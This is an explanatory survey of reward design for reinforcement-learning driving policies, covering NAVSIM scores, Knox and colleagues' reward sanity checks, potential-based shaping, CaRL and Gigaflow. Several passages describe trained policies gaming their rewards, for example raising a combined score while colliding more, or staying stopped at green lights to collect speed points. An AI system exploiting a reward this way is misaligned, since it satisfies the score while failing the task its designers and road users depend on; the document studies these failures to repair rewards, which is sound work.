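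An unsafe plan gets only S, which is at most 1. A safe plan gets between 2 and 2.75, so progress can't make up for failing a safety test. Time-to-collision (TTC) is now a gate as well, so a plan that drives too close can no longer outscore one that brakes hard. The continuous part also gives GRPO a learning signal when every plan in the group fails, because a plan that collides later gets a higher reward than one that collides at once.

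Sun and colleagues trained the same policy with this reward and with ordinary PDMS:

| Reward | No collision | Drivable area | TTC | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 98.7 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| PDMS | 98.2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
| Layered reward | 98.7 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 87.2 | 91.7 |

Progress rose by 5.2 points with either PDMS or the layered reward, but the two safety scores, collision and TTC, fell only with PDMS.

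The network in Yao, Sun and colleagues' *HAD* (2026) has a separate output for each metric. Within a group of 25 similar trajectories, the algorithm compares the plans on each metric separately, such as collisions or progress, and only then adds up the results with preset weights. Replacing a single combined reward with separate ones raised the EPDMS from 87.8 to 88.6. The progress score fell from 88.1 to 87.4, while the collision, drivable-area and TTC scores each rose by between 0.3 and 0.6 points.

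Yao and colleagues also report that their system, HAD, beats an earlier system, DiffRefiner, by 2.4 points. That comparison is doubtful, because DiffRefiner equals or beats HAD on all nine sub-scores in the same table. The two total scores may come from different versions of the scoring program.

Ma and colleagues left PDMS as it was and added a progress bonus:

bonus = λ·EP·(2 − EP)

A plan receives the progress bonus only if it passes the collision, drivable-area, time-to-collision and comfort tests. The bonus flattens out as progress nears 1, so a plan gains little from the last few metres. With λ = 1, PDMS rose from 88.738 to 88.840, a gain of 0.101 before rounding. With λ = 0.5 the gain was 0.010, and with λ = 2 the score fell by 0.018.

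For comparison, when NAVSIM's designers trained one planner three times with different random seeds, the standard deviation of its PDMS was 0.56. CARE-Drive's gain is less than a fifth of that, so it could easily be due to chance. The gains from separating the metrics (0.8 points) and from the layered reward (0.6 points) are not far above the standard deviation. In the RefineDrive experiment, the sub-scores are more informative than the total.

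Ma and colleagues also tried subtracting extra points for collisions and for leaving the road. When they did this in the last stage of training, the number of test scenes with a collision fell from 204 to 201, but the number where the car left the road rose from 497 to 522. The extra penalties may have made so little difference because the gates already reduce the score to 0 in most of these cases.

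### How a policy can score well and drive badly

Yang and colleagues warn that a policy can raise a combined score by exploiting an easy component without driving better overall. The PDMS row in the RefineDrive table is a measured example. Training raised the total by 2.5 points even though the car hit things and drove too close more often, because the extra progress added more to the score than the lost safety took away.

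In a second example, Chen and colleagues trained a policy on PDMS and tested it on Bench2Drive, a benchmark built on the CARLA simulator in which other cars react. The driving score rose from 40.2 to 55.0, but the benchmark's comfort score fell from 42.9 to 14.8. PDMS has a comfort term, but it is a yes-or-no test that almost every plan in the NAVSIM data passes. If every plan in a group passes, the comfort term gives the smoother ones no advantage under GRPO.

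High scores on NAVSIM also don't reliably carry over to reactive traffic. In the results that Yang and colleagues collected, the planner EvaDrive has a higher PDMS than AutoVLA (94.9 against 89.1) but succeeds on fewer Bench2Drive routes (40.5 per cent against 57.7 per cent). The two systems differ in too many ways to attribute the reversed ranking to the score alone.

ZTRS learned only from scores on recorded scenes, but its designers conclude from tests in HUGSIM, a simulator with realistic images and some aggressive traffic, that it did not simply exploit the score. *HAD* reports that ZTRS covered 42.6 per cent of its HUGSIM routes on average, compared with 38.0 per cent for a similar system trained partly on human driving. On HUGSIM's own combined score, though, the two systems were almost level, at 28.9 and 28.6.

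The best planners now score about as well as human drivers on PDMS. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports 94.6, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers in the recordings. Its planner makes more progress than the humans but has a lower collision score, 99.1 against 100. The human PDMS is high partly because the benchmark's designers removed every scene in which the human scored below 0.8. Yang and colleagues consider the benchmark close to saturated and recommend harder scenes such as navhard.

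### What the scores leave out

Other road users in NAVSIM follow their recorded trajectories, so a plan gets no credit for yielding when that would have let someone else go first. The scoring also largely ignores traffic behind the ego vehicle. It doesn't treat being hit from behind as the ego vehicle's fault, so a plan that brakes suddenly in front of a close follower can keep its full collision score.

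PDMS does not directly count anything that happens after four seconds, so a car approaching a sharp bend much too fast can get full marks if the bend is five seconds away. NAVSIM compares PDMS with results from 15-second simulations and finds that the two agree better as the scored plan lengthens from two seconds to eight. It keeps four seconds as the standard, partly because the planner gets no new information while the plan runs. The second stage of navhard extends the test, but the training rewards described above cover only a single plan.

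PDMS doesn't cover traffic lights or stop signs, and EPDMS adds traffic lights but not stop signs. Chen and colleagues also point out that a plan can score highly while taking the wrong road. For example, if it goes straight at a fork where the driver should bear right, it can still score well because it is safe and legal.

### Learned scores

Chen and colleagues tried to fill these gaps with a learned reward model. It is a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text, with about a billion parameters. It receives the front camera image, the navigation command and a proposed trajectory, and generates written reasoning and seven scores. Five are the PDMS sub-scores. The other two are command following, which measures whether the plan takes the right direction, and legality, which is 0 for running a red light and 0.5 for crossing a solid line.

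The simulator supplied the training labels for the PDMS sub-scores, and a larger vision-language model supplied those for legality. On 5,000 test samples, the reward model agreed with the labels in 99.9 per cent of cases for command following and 97.6 per cent for legality. Agreement was lowest, at about 81 per cent, for collisions and for the drivable area, the two sub-scores that act as gates in PDMS.

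The Bench2Drive experiment compared policies trained with different rewards:

| Reward | Driving score | Success rate (%) | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (copying human driving only) | 40.2 | 14.5 | 42.9 |
| PDMS estimated by the reward model | 51.4 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
| PDMS calculated by formula | 55.0 | 25.0 | 14.8 |
| Formula plus learned command following and legality | 57.1 | 27.2 | 11.4 |

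The formula was the better reward where the program could calculate it, but it needs a detailed map and the exact position of every road user, while the learned model needs only an image. Using the formula for what it covers and the learned model for the rest gave the best result overall, but also the worst comfort.

### Rewards for driving like a human

Another option is to reward the policy for staying close to the recorded human drive. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, do this at every step:

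r = α₃·exp(−α₁·δ/(κ + ε)) + (1 − α₃)·exp(−α₂·|v − v_human|)

Here δ is the distance between the ego vehicle and the human's position at the same moment, and κ is the distance the human covered in the last step. The α values set the scale and balance of the two terms, and ε prevents division by zero when the human is standing still. Dividing by κ allows for larger errors at higher speeds. If the human covers 1 metre per step, a 1-metre error lowers the reward as much as a 2-metre error does when the human covers 2 metres per step. The drive ends with a fixed penalty if the ego vehicle collides, leaves the road or strays too far from the recording, so the reward depends on more than closeness to the human's position.

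On a standard nuPlan test with reacting traffic, a small network trained this way scored 86.51, compared with 83.31 for the best earlier planner trained on human driving. The same network scored only 32.36 when trained to copy the human's actions directly, which suggests that most of the benefit came from training in simulation, where the policy could learn to correct its own mistakes. The comparison excludes planners trained mainly on rule-based rewards, so it doesn't show which kind of reward is better.

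Yao and colleagues got much worse results when they rewarded closeness to the human drive. With this as the only reward, their whole-plan system had an EPDMS of 62.6, and only 3.9 per cent of its plans passed the extended comfort test. Adding closeness to a PDMS reward lowered EPDMS from 87.8 to 86.9. Their policy receives one score for a finished plan and never has to recover from an error, which may explain part of the difference.

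DriveMLP's reward also depends on other traffic not reacting to the ego vehicle during training. If other cars did react, the human's recorded path might no longer be sensible, but the policy would still get points for following it.

### Which parts predict the future?

PDMS and EPDMS are mostly case-based rewards, because people chose the events, most of the thresholds and all the weights. The collision and drivable-area gates use the recorded future rather than a prediction. That recording is available in training but not on the road.

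Two of the terms look ahead. The time-to-collision (TTC) term projects the ego vehicle forward at its current speed and direction, and the progress term depends on a reference planner's search for the safe plan that travels furthest. When a planner uses the score to choose a trajectory on a real road, a network also has to predict the other sub-scores from camera images.

None of these calculations accounts for the car ahead braking harder than it did in the recording, which RSS does cover. A plan that tailgates at the same speed as the car ahead can therefore pass every safety test if that car didn't brake in the recording.

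## What errors do hand-set rewards contain, and how are they found?

A reward function can contain errors that its designer doesn't notice, even after training. Knox and colleagues (2021; journal version 2023) looked for such errors in 19 publications from 2017 to 2020 on reinforcement learning for driving. They examined ten of the publications closely, and for nine of those they had to ask the researchers for missing details, such as the discount factor or the conditions that end a drive.

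"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" applies eight "sanity checks" to hand-set rewards. Most of the checks need no training runs. The paper treats failing any of the first five as a flaw in the reward, and failing any of the last three as a warning.

| Check | What counts as a failure | Failures in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | Extra reward for helpful-looking behaviour may change which policy is best | 13 of 19 used shaping |
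| 2. Preference order | The worse of two drives gets the higher return | 7 of 9 |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The reward favours driving even at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 |
| 4. Loopholes | The policy earns more by behaving badly | One mild case |
| 5. Missing attributes | An outcome that people care about has no term | 10 of 10 |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | No count |
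| 7. Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until the policy looks right | 8 of 8 who described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The publication leaves out part of the training problem | 9 of 10 |

### Reward shaping

Reward shaping means adding reward for behaviour thought to help, on top of the reward for the desired outcome. Some of the surveyed rewards gave points for overtaking or for keeping away from other cars. Others subtracted points for changing lanes, leaving the lane centre or steering away from straight ahead. These rewards and penalties encourage sensible driving in most traffic, but a penalty for changing lanes also applies when the ego vehicle changes lanes to avoid an unpredictable pedestrian.

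Shaping can change which policy scores highest. Suppose a car gets 100 points for arriving and loses 1 point per second. Policy A arrives in 60 seconds and scores 40. Policy B lets six cars pass, then overtakes all six, arrives in 80 seconds and scores 20. If the designer adds 5 points for each car overtaken, B scores 50 and A still scores 40. A better learning algorithm would only find policy B more reliably. Shaping can also speed up training while making the highest-scoring policy worse, so the designer may think it helped.

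There is a safe way to do it, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), the potential, and changes the reward to

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state and γ the discount factor. In the overtaking example, Φ could be 5 points for each of the six cars that is behind the ego vehicle. Ignoring discounting, the ego then gains 5 points when it passes a car and loses 5 when a car passes it, so policy B gets nothing for dropping back.

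When the extra rewards are added up over an endless drive, every potential cancels except that of the starting state s₀, leaving −Φ(s₀). This is the same for every drive that starts there. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proved that this preserves the order of preference among all such drives, as well as the best policy. If a drive ends after a finite number of steps, the potential of the last state also remains, so designers need to set it to zero.

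Knox and colleagues closely examined eight of the 13 shaped rewards. None of the eight papers separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed such a guarantee. Only two acknowledged using shaping. One of these, on a racing game, reported that the car kept to the middle of the track instead of taking the best line.

### A crash or a parked car

A designer can check whether a reward ranks drives correctly by calculating its return for two drives whose ranking almost everyone would agree on. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They tested nine of the ten rewards this way, because collisions were impossible in the tenth task. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed a higher return.

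The reward published with the CARLA simulator in 2017 is one of the seven that score a crashing car above a parked one. It gave 1 point per metre travelled and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracted up to 2 points for being in the wrong lane, and 0.00002 times the collision damage. Suppose a car speeds up to 60 km/h and crashes halfway along a 1-kilometre route. With the full lane penalty and total damage counted as 1, it gets 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501 points. A parked car gets 0.

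Another of the seven subtracted 100 points for a collision, but it also added points equal to the car's speed in km/h every tenth of a second. At 60 km/h, the car earns 120 points in 0.2 seconds, more than it loses by hitting another vehicle.

These calculations depend on assumptions about route lengths and speeds, which some of the publications did not state. They also leave out discounting, although nearly all the systems used it in training. Knox and colleagues expect other reasonable assumptions to lead to the same conclusions.

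### The blocked road

A penalty for lost time can cause a similar error. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car blocked by a static obstacle. A human driver would wait, but if the penalty for waiting eventually exceeds the penalty for a collision, the policy may learn to drive into the obstacle.

Suppose a reward subtracts 0.1 points for each tenth of a second and 50 points for a collision, which ends the drive. Without discounting, crashing at once loses fewer points than waiting more than 50 seconds. With a discount factor of 0.99, even an endless wait loses only 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 points, so the 50-point penalty is enough to keep the car waiting. If the designer later raises the discount factor to 0.999 so that the policy plans further ahead, an endless wait loses 100 points, and an immediate crash again scores higher.

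One of the surveyed rewards has a similar problem. It penalises driving below a target speed, and under the survey's assumptions a stationary car loses about 10 points per second. The penalty for a collision is 50 points, so standing still for more than about five seconds is penalised more than a collision. But the policy can lower its own target speed, which would reduce the penalty for waiting.

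### How many crashes does a reward accept?

Two of the nine rewards gave the parked car a higher return than the crash. But a car that drives doesn't crash every time, so Knox and colleagues also calculated how often it could crash before the reward favoured leaving it parked. At the **indifference point**, driving and parking have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

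Suppose a route is 10 km long, each kilometre earns 1 point, and a collision subtracts 10 points. A successful drive scores 10 points, a crash halfway scores 5 − 10 = −5, and a parked car scores 0. If p is the share of drives that succeed, driving and parking have the same average score when 10p − 5(1 − p) = 0. This gives p = 1/3, or two crashes for every successful drive. Those three drives cover 5 + 5 + 10 = 20 km, so a car that crashes once every 10 km scores the same on average as a parked one.

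The result doesn't depend on the length of the route. For a route of L km and a penalty of C points, the equation gives

p/(1 − p) = C/L − ½

This is the number of successful drives per crash. Each successful drive covers L km and each crash adds half a route, so the distance per crash is

(C/L − ½ + ½) × L = C

If a car earns 1 point per kilometre and nothing while parked, driving scores higher than parking only when the average number of kilometres between crashes is greater than the crash penalty in points. A designer who wants no more than one crash in 100,000 km therefore needs a penalty of at least 100,000 points.

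Published rewards were far from this. One of the two that passed the crash test was for crossing a junction, a distance of about 20 metres. It gave 1 point for getting across, and subtracted 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. A successful crossing scored 0.8, a crash −10.1, and a car that never moved −1 by the 20-second time limit. The indifference point was a 0.83 chance of success, where crossing and staying still had the same expected score. Crossing could therefore score as well as staying still even with about one crash in six attempts, or one every 110 metres.

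The strictest of the nine rewards accepted a crash about every kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that 16- and 17-year-old Americans who are over the legal alcohol limit crash about 2,000 times less often than that. So none of the nine rewards required the car to drive more safely than a drunk teenager. (One of them was for the racing game, which they don't think real-world standards should apply to.)

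The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough. It combines police-reported crash rates for the age group with a 37-fold increase in risk from alcohol, and police reports miss many minor collisions. But the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 2,000 to change the result.

### Would a larger penalty stop the car from moving?

Such large penalties may teach an untrained policy to stay parked, so that it never gets the practice it needs. An untrained policy crashes often. If it earns one point per kilometre but crashes once per kilometre, at a penalty of 2,000 points, it loses a net 1,999 points for every kilometre driven, while a parked car loses nothing.

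Knox and colleagues reply that the true reward describes the task, so it shouldn't depend on how well the policy currently drives. They suggest using a smaller penalty as temporary shaping and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. In the example, a penalty of 0.5 points would make driving worthwhile for the beginner. Once the policy can drive 100 km between crashes, the designer could raise the penalty to 50. Training could also start from a policy that already drives reasonably well. Knox and colleagues did not test either remedy.

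Later experiments give the objection some support. *DriveMind* (2025) compared several published rewards and found that those with only penalties produced cars that barely moved. The algorithm optimized these rewards correctly, because a parked car gets the highest possible return when nothing rewards progress. A reward for smooth driving with large safety penalties often produced overly cautious driving, which is closer to the case the objection describes.

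### Loopholes and trial and error

A loophole is a way to earn more reward by doing something the designer doesn't want. For example, a car that gets points for moving towards its goal, but loses none for moving away, can drive in circles and collect points on every lap. To find out whether the reward causes bad behaviour, Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the return of the observed drive with that of the same drive with only the bad behaviour removed. If the observed drive has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. Otherwise, the policy may not have learned well enough.

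A review of 19 publications found no catastrophic loopholes in their reward functions, perhaps because the designers had already removed them by trial and error. All eight research groups that described their process had set some weights, trained a policy, watched it drive and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied.

*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a typical case. A large reward for speed taught the policy to keep accelerating, and the car soon crashed. After the researchers made this reward much smaller, the car learned to change lanes to avoid collisions, but it kept switching between two or three lanes. The researchers then added a constant reward for driving in the rightmost lane.

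A reward tuned by trial and error may suit only the algorithm, simulator and training time that the designers used. Another algorithm may then look worse in a comparison because nobody tuned the reward for it. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for shaping terms that the designers keep separate from the true reward, and when the observed behaviour changes the designers' view of good driving.

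### Missing and redundant terms

All ten rewards lacked a term for at least one item on a list that included fuel use, wear on the car, passenger experience and effects on people outside the car. Knox and colleagues call this check highly subjective because there is no agreed list and some terms partly cover others. For example, a penalty on acceleration also reduces fuel use.

The choice of reward terms also affects which parts of a scene the policy uses. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) used 50 recorded traffic scenes to compare policies with the same network design and training data but different rewards. The share of attention given to the planned route differed by a factor of two between the policies with the fewest and the most reward terms. Attention here is the weight the network gives each input, which is only indirect evidence of how the car will drive.

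Redundant terms can give one outcome too much influence. If a reward has a collision penalty and also subtracts repair costs, it counts damage to the ego vehicle twice. The designer can fix this by limiting the collision penalty to injuries and damage to other property.

### Do newer rewards pass the same checks?

The survey's counts describe rewards from 2017 to 2020. Designers have since begun to take rewards from benchmark metrics, and Yang and colleagues include this among the main methods in their 2026 survey. But shaping is still common. In their 2025 review, Delavari and colleagues list rewards for pointing the car along the lane and for steering smoothly as common terms. They also describe a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a car would also receive while parked.

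NAVSIM's PDMS passes the crash test, because a plan that hits another car scores 0 and a car that never moves scores 0.58. Its indifference point is less reassuring. A policy that plans perfectly (scoring 1) in 58 per cent of scenes and hits another car in the other 42 per cent has the same average score as a car that never moves.

The layered reward that Sun and colleagues introduced in 2026 is stricter. With full marks for safety, a parked car gets 2.5 points and a perfect plan gets 2.75, while a collision gets between 0 and 1. The indifference point, at which risky driving scores the same on average as not driving at all, is between one collision in 11 plans and one in 7, depending on the colliding plan's score. Trained policies collide much less often than this under either reward, because they aren't limited to those two options and avoiding a collision nearly always scores higher than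 having one.

The 2025 version of CARLA's driving score can rank a car that crashes above one that stays parked. A car that hits another vehicle halfway along its route and stops there scores 50/1.7, or about 29, while a parked car scores 0. This matters less in a competition, where every entrant has to drive, but it would be a serious flaw in a reward.

### Measuring agreement with people

Comparing two drives can reveal an error but doesn't measure how well a reward agrees with people overall. Muslimani and colleagues therefore extended the check to many pairs and combined the results in a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

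σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank oppositely. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

In one driving example, a reward function gives 10 points for a successful drive, 0 for a parked car and −50 for a crash. A policy that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above the parked car. Most people would rather leave the car parked. The successful drive, the parked car, the crash and the risky policy form six pairs, and the reward ranks five of them as people would. Its alignment score is the number of correct pairs minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by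 the total, or (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Because every pair counts equally, a reward can score high and still rank the most important pair incorrectly.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 people who work with reinforcement learning. The participants had to choose the better of two rewards for a simple grid game. They were right 65 per cent of the time without the score and 93 per cent with it.

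Designing a reward is harder than choosing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Policies trained on these rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts when the designers had seen the score, and in 20 per cent when they hadn't. The groups had only six and five people, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The work was slow, and designers made an average of 44 adjustments each with the score and 50 without it.

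People can also help repair a reward that has already produced bad behaviour. The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trains a policy on a hand-set reward. People compare this policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy, and the method then corrects the reward only for steps that had wrongly received a high value.

### Checking a reward before training

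All these checks rely on a sample of drives, and the worst error may occur in a drive that nobody thought to include. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) uses a model checker to search more thoroughly. A model checker is a program that takes a formal description of a system and a property the system should always have, then explores every state the system can reach. If it finds a state that violates the property, it can return the sequence of steps that led there.

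To make this possible, Gu wrote the reward as an automaton, similar to the reward machines described earlier, with separate running totals for safety, progress and comfort. It has four states:

- **Normal driving:** all three totals grow steadily.
- **Too close to an obstacle:** the safety total falls and the other two stop growing.
- **Moving away from the goal:** the progress total falls.
- **Accelerating or turning too sharply:** the comfort total falls.

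A model checker called UPPAAL ran this automaton together with models of the ego vehicle and the surrounding traffic. Some of the properties Gu checked were simple, such as whether the automaton always enters the correct state when the car gets too close to something. Another concerned the weights. Whenever the car is too close, the weighted total should satisfy

w₁·safety + w₂·comfort + w₃·progress ≤ 0

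A check of the reward weights fails if the car can reach a state where its progress points outweigh the safety penalty. Gu found weights with this mistake in a left-turn scenario at a junction and used the results to choose better ones. The checks took less than 20 seconds.

UPPAAL can also check whether any safe path to the goal exists, and this check took under three seconds in the same scenario. On the blocked road it would find no safe path, so the designer would know before training that the reward has to make waiting the best choice.

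The results depend on how accurate the formal model is. When Gu deliberately rounded positions and speeds to one decimal place, the car sometimes came too close to an obstacle even though it was following a strategy that UPPAAL had calculated to be safe. Taking sensor readings too far apart had the same effect. The obstacles also followed fixed paths. In earlier work with the same tool, the time needed to calculate a safe strategy grew exponentially with the length of the drive, so checking a long trip through a city this way may be impractical. A model checker can test only the properties that someone has written down, so it won't reveal that a reward has no term for passenger comfort unless the designer writes a property that covers comfort.

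Designers can also check written properties during training, without searching every state. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues wrote formulas for the driving behaviours they wanted on a simulated motorway. After every 100,000 training steps, they ran 100 test drives and recorded how often the policy satisfied each formula. This method works in an ordinary simulator, but it can reveal an error in the reward only after the error has begun to affect how the policy drives.

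## Does a simpler reward with more training avoid these errors?

Designers can shorten the list of reward terms instead of checking a long one for errors. Jaeger and colleagues did this in 2025 with CaRL, a policy that earns reward only by making progress along its route. They argue that adding up many terms creates loopholes and prevents the policy from improving with more training. A simple reward gives a policy less guidance early in training, but they expect a large enough training run to make up for that.

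### Rewarding only route completion

At each step, CaRL's reward is

rₜ = RCₜ × ∏pₜ − T

RCₜ is the percentage of the route that the car covers in step t. Each pₜ is a soft penalty, a factor that drops below 1 when the car breaks a rule it may sometimes have to break, such as the speed limit. A serious infraction, such as a collision, ends the drive, so the car loses the reward it could have earned on the rest of the route. T is an extra penalty at that moment, equal to 1 for a collision or running a red light and 0 for everything else.

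Suppose the car covers 0.1 per cent of the route in one step. It is 4 km/h over the speed limit, which gives a factor of 0.5, and its time-to-collision is too short, which gives another 0.5. The reward for the step is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. Because the factors multiply progress, a parked car receives no reward even though it obeys the speed limit.

Jaeger and colleagues give three principles for the design. First, the total reward is limited to 100 points per route, so a car can't collect points forever by repeating some trick. Second, the reward specifies what the car should achieve but not how, so it needs no hand-written planner to calculate a target speed or position. Third, the best possible policy under the reward is also the best under the test metric, because a car that finishes without an infraction gets full marks on both.

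### The policy that waited at green lights

The researchers compared this reward with Roach's, a widely used CARLA policy from 2021. Roach's reward adds up terms for how close the car is to a desired speed, position and orientation, which hand-written rules calculate at every step. This gives the policy detailed feedback on every action, but it also teaches the policy any mistakes in the rules, because following the rules earns the highest score.

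The speed term had a loophole that let a car score well without moving. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward at every step. CARLA's lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly, and some policies learned to stay stopped when the light turned green. Suppose a light is red for 30 seconds and green for 5, and the car gets 1 point for each second at the desired speed. A car that never moves collects 30 of the 35 possible points with little risk of a collision, while a policy early in training that drives when the light turns green may crash and collect fewer.

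After about 2 million training steps, one policy was waiting at green lights. Many policies later stopped doing this, but even a fully trained one slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light, then sped up to 5 after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues think slowing down improved its chances of reaching the next light while it was red. CaRL's reward gives no credit for waiting.

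Roach's training also ended the drive if the car strayed more than 3.5 metres from the lane a route planner had chosen in advance. The policy therefore changed lanes at preset places, sometimes into the path of another car.

### Larger mini-batches

PPO, the algorithm behind both policies, calculates each update from a mini-batch of recorded steps. Larger mini-batches make it practical to run many simulators in parallel and so to train on much more data. Jaeger and colleagues trained policies on both rewards with mini-batches of 256 and 1,024 steps, using five random seeds for each combination. They tested the policies on longest6 v2, a set of 36 CARLA routes with staged hazards. The table gives the average driving scores and their standard deviations:

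| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the smaller mini-batch, the detailed reward worked better, which agrees with earlier reports that simple rewards gave too little feedback in traffic. With the larger mini-batch, the simple reward worked better. The car trained on Roach's reward stood still on many routes, which scored well for position and orientation. By the end of training it had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer.

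Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger mini-batches make the updates smoother. Random variation between small mini-batches can move a policy away from mediocre behavior such as standing still, while smoother updates may leave it there. CaRL's reward gives nothing for standing still, so the policy is less likely to get stuck doing it.

This explanation is a hypothesis. The car may instead have needed more updates to learn to steer. Training used 10 million steps in total, so a mini-batch four times as large meant a quarter as many updates. CaRL's score rose despite the same reduction, so the two rewards respond differently, but the reason is uncertain. The experiment tested only one detailed reward, and others may not fail in the same way.

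In *CRAFT*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) defend detailed feedback. They point out that collisions and other critical events are rare, so a policy learns little from them about most of the situations it meets. Their method scores many alternative trajectories at every step, then uses the collisions and violations that actually occur to correct the bias in these scores. Their objection to sparse feedback applies only partly to CaRL, which gets feedback on progress at every step but learns about most dangers only when a drive ends.

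### How much did the reward contribute?

Jaeger and colleagues then trained CaRL on 300 million steps with a mini-batch of 16,384, which took a week on eight GPUs. It scored 64, compared with 22 for Roach with its published settings. They measured the score after each group of changes:

| Change | Driving score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Roach with its published settings | 22 |
| New training settings | 34 |
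| CaRL's reward and a mini-batch of 1,024 | 38 |
| Small changes to the training and the network | 41 |
| Wider but coarser view of the surroundings | 31 |
| 300 million steps and a mini-batch of 16,384 | 64 |

The new reward and the larger mini-batch together added 4 points, while the final increase in scale added 33. The new reward may have made that increase possible, since training with Roach's reward had failed with a mini-batch of 1,024. But the researchers didn't train a policy on Roach's reward for 300 million steps, for example by using small mini-batches and taking more time, so it isn't clear how much of the final score depends on the reward.

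The rule-based planner PDM-Lite scored 73, higher than CaRL. All these planners get the exact positions of other road users from the simulator. PDM-Lite also receives the type and settings of each staged hazard, and has special rules for some of these hazards. No real car has this information. CaRL drove 31 per cent faster than PDM-Lite but completed less of its routes on average (82 per cent against 100), often because it missed a motorway exit.

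### The choices that remain in CaRL

CaRL's formula is short, but its parts contain more than a dozen hand-set numbers. Six events end a drive in CARLA:

- hitting something
- leaving the road
- running a red light
- passing a stop sign without stopping
- straying more than 30 metres from the route
- standing almost still for more than 90 seconds

There are also five soft penalties:

| Behaviour | Factor |
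|---|---|
| Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
| Driving away from the lane centre | Falls from 1 to 0 at the lane marking |
| Speeding | Falls from 1 to 0 at 8 km/h over the limit |
| Short time-to-collision | 0.5 |
| Exceeding comfort limits | Falls from 1 to 0.5 as the car exceeds more of the six limits |

The last two penalties continue for 500 steps, or 50 seconds of driving, after the violation.

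The lane-centre penalty is close to an instruction on how to drive. Without it, the policy still learned to drive but ignored the lanes. The comfort limits are loose enough to allow braking at 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity, and Jaeger and colleagues warn that the drive might be uncomfortable in a real car.

The reward also fails the crash test proposed by Knox and colleagues. On a 1-kilometre route, every 10 metres earns 1 point, so a car that crashes halfway gets 49 points after the collision penalty, while a parked car gets 0. The designers kept the penalty small so that a policy early in training wouldn't lose points by starting to drive.

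A car that crashes mainly loses the reward it would have earned on the rest of the route, so it loses less near the end. If it crashes 20 metres before the finish, it loses only 3 points. Discounting also limits the loss on long routes. At CaRL's discount factor of 0.99 and average speed of 16 km/h, the rest of even a very long route is worth about 4.6 points, so the car loses less than 6 in a collision.

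In nuPlan, each simulation lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route earlier. A car that had finished had nothing more to gain by avoiding a collision, and the policies drove aggressively. Jaeger and colleagues therefore added a survival bonus to the reward, which gives the car up to 60 of the 100 points for keeping the drive going.

They then tried a version closer to the rewards they had criticised. They added the terms for time-to-collision, comfort and speeding to progress, using the benchmark's weights, instead of multiplying progress by them as penalties. They also doubled the training data to a billion steps. The score in reactive traffic rose from 90.6 to 93.1, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the extra data.

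In early CARLA experiments, the same kind of weighted sum made the results worse, because a parked car gets the maximum score for speed, comfort and time-to-collision. In nuPlan, the car starts at the speed of the human driver in the recording, so the policy can't begin by standing still. So whether a weighted sum works can depend on how the simulator starts each drive.

### Gigaflow: self-play with random weights

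In self-play, the same policy controls many or all of the cars in a simulation, so it learns from traffic that changes as it improves. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a policy this way at Apple on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, about a trillion steps, in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). Their simulator is called Gigaflow, and other researchers also use that name for the policy.

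The researchers describe their reward as minimalistic, but it is a weighted sum of ten terms. These are the main ones, with w standing for the weight:

| Event | Points | Range of w in training | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | 1 | Fixed | Fixed |
| Collision | −(w + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Leaving the road | −w | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Crossing a stop line on red | −w | 0 to 1 | 1 |
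| Exceeding a comfort limit | −w | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Driving forward along the lane | w per second | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Reversing | −w per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.005 |

The remaining terms reward the car for facing along its lane and staying near the centre, and subtract a tiny amount for time spent moving.

Each car draws most of its reward weights at random at the start of a drive, and the policy receives them as an input. A car with a collision weight near 0 can drive aggressively, while one with a weight near 3 drives cautiously, and a single network learns the whole range. The policy doesn't receive the other cars' weights, so it also learns to drive among cars whose behaviour is hard to predict.

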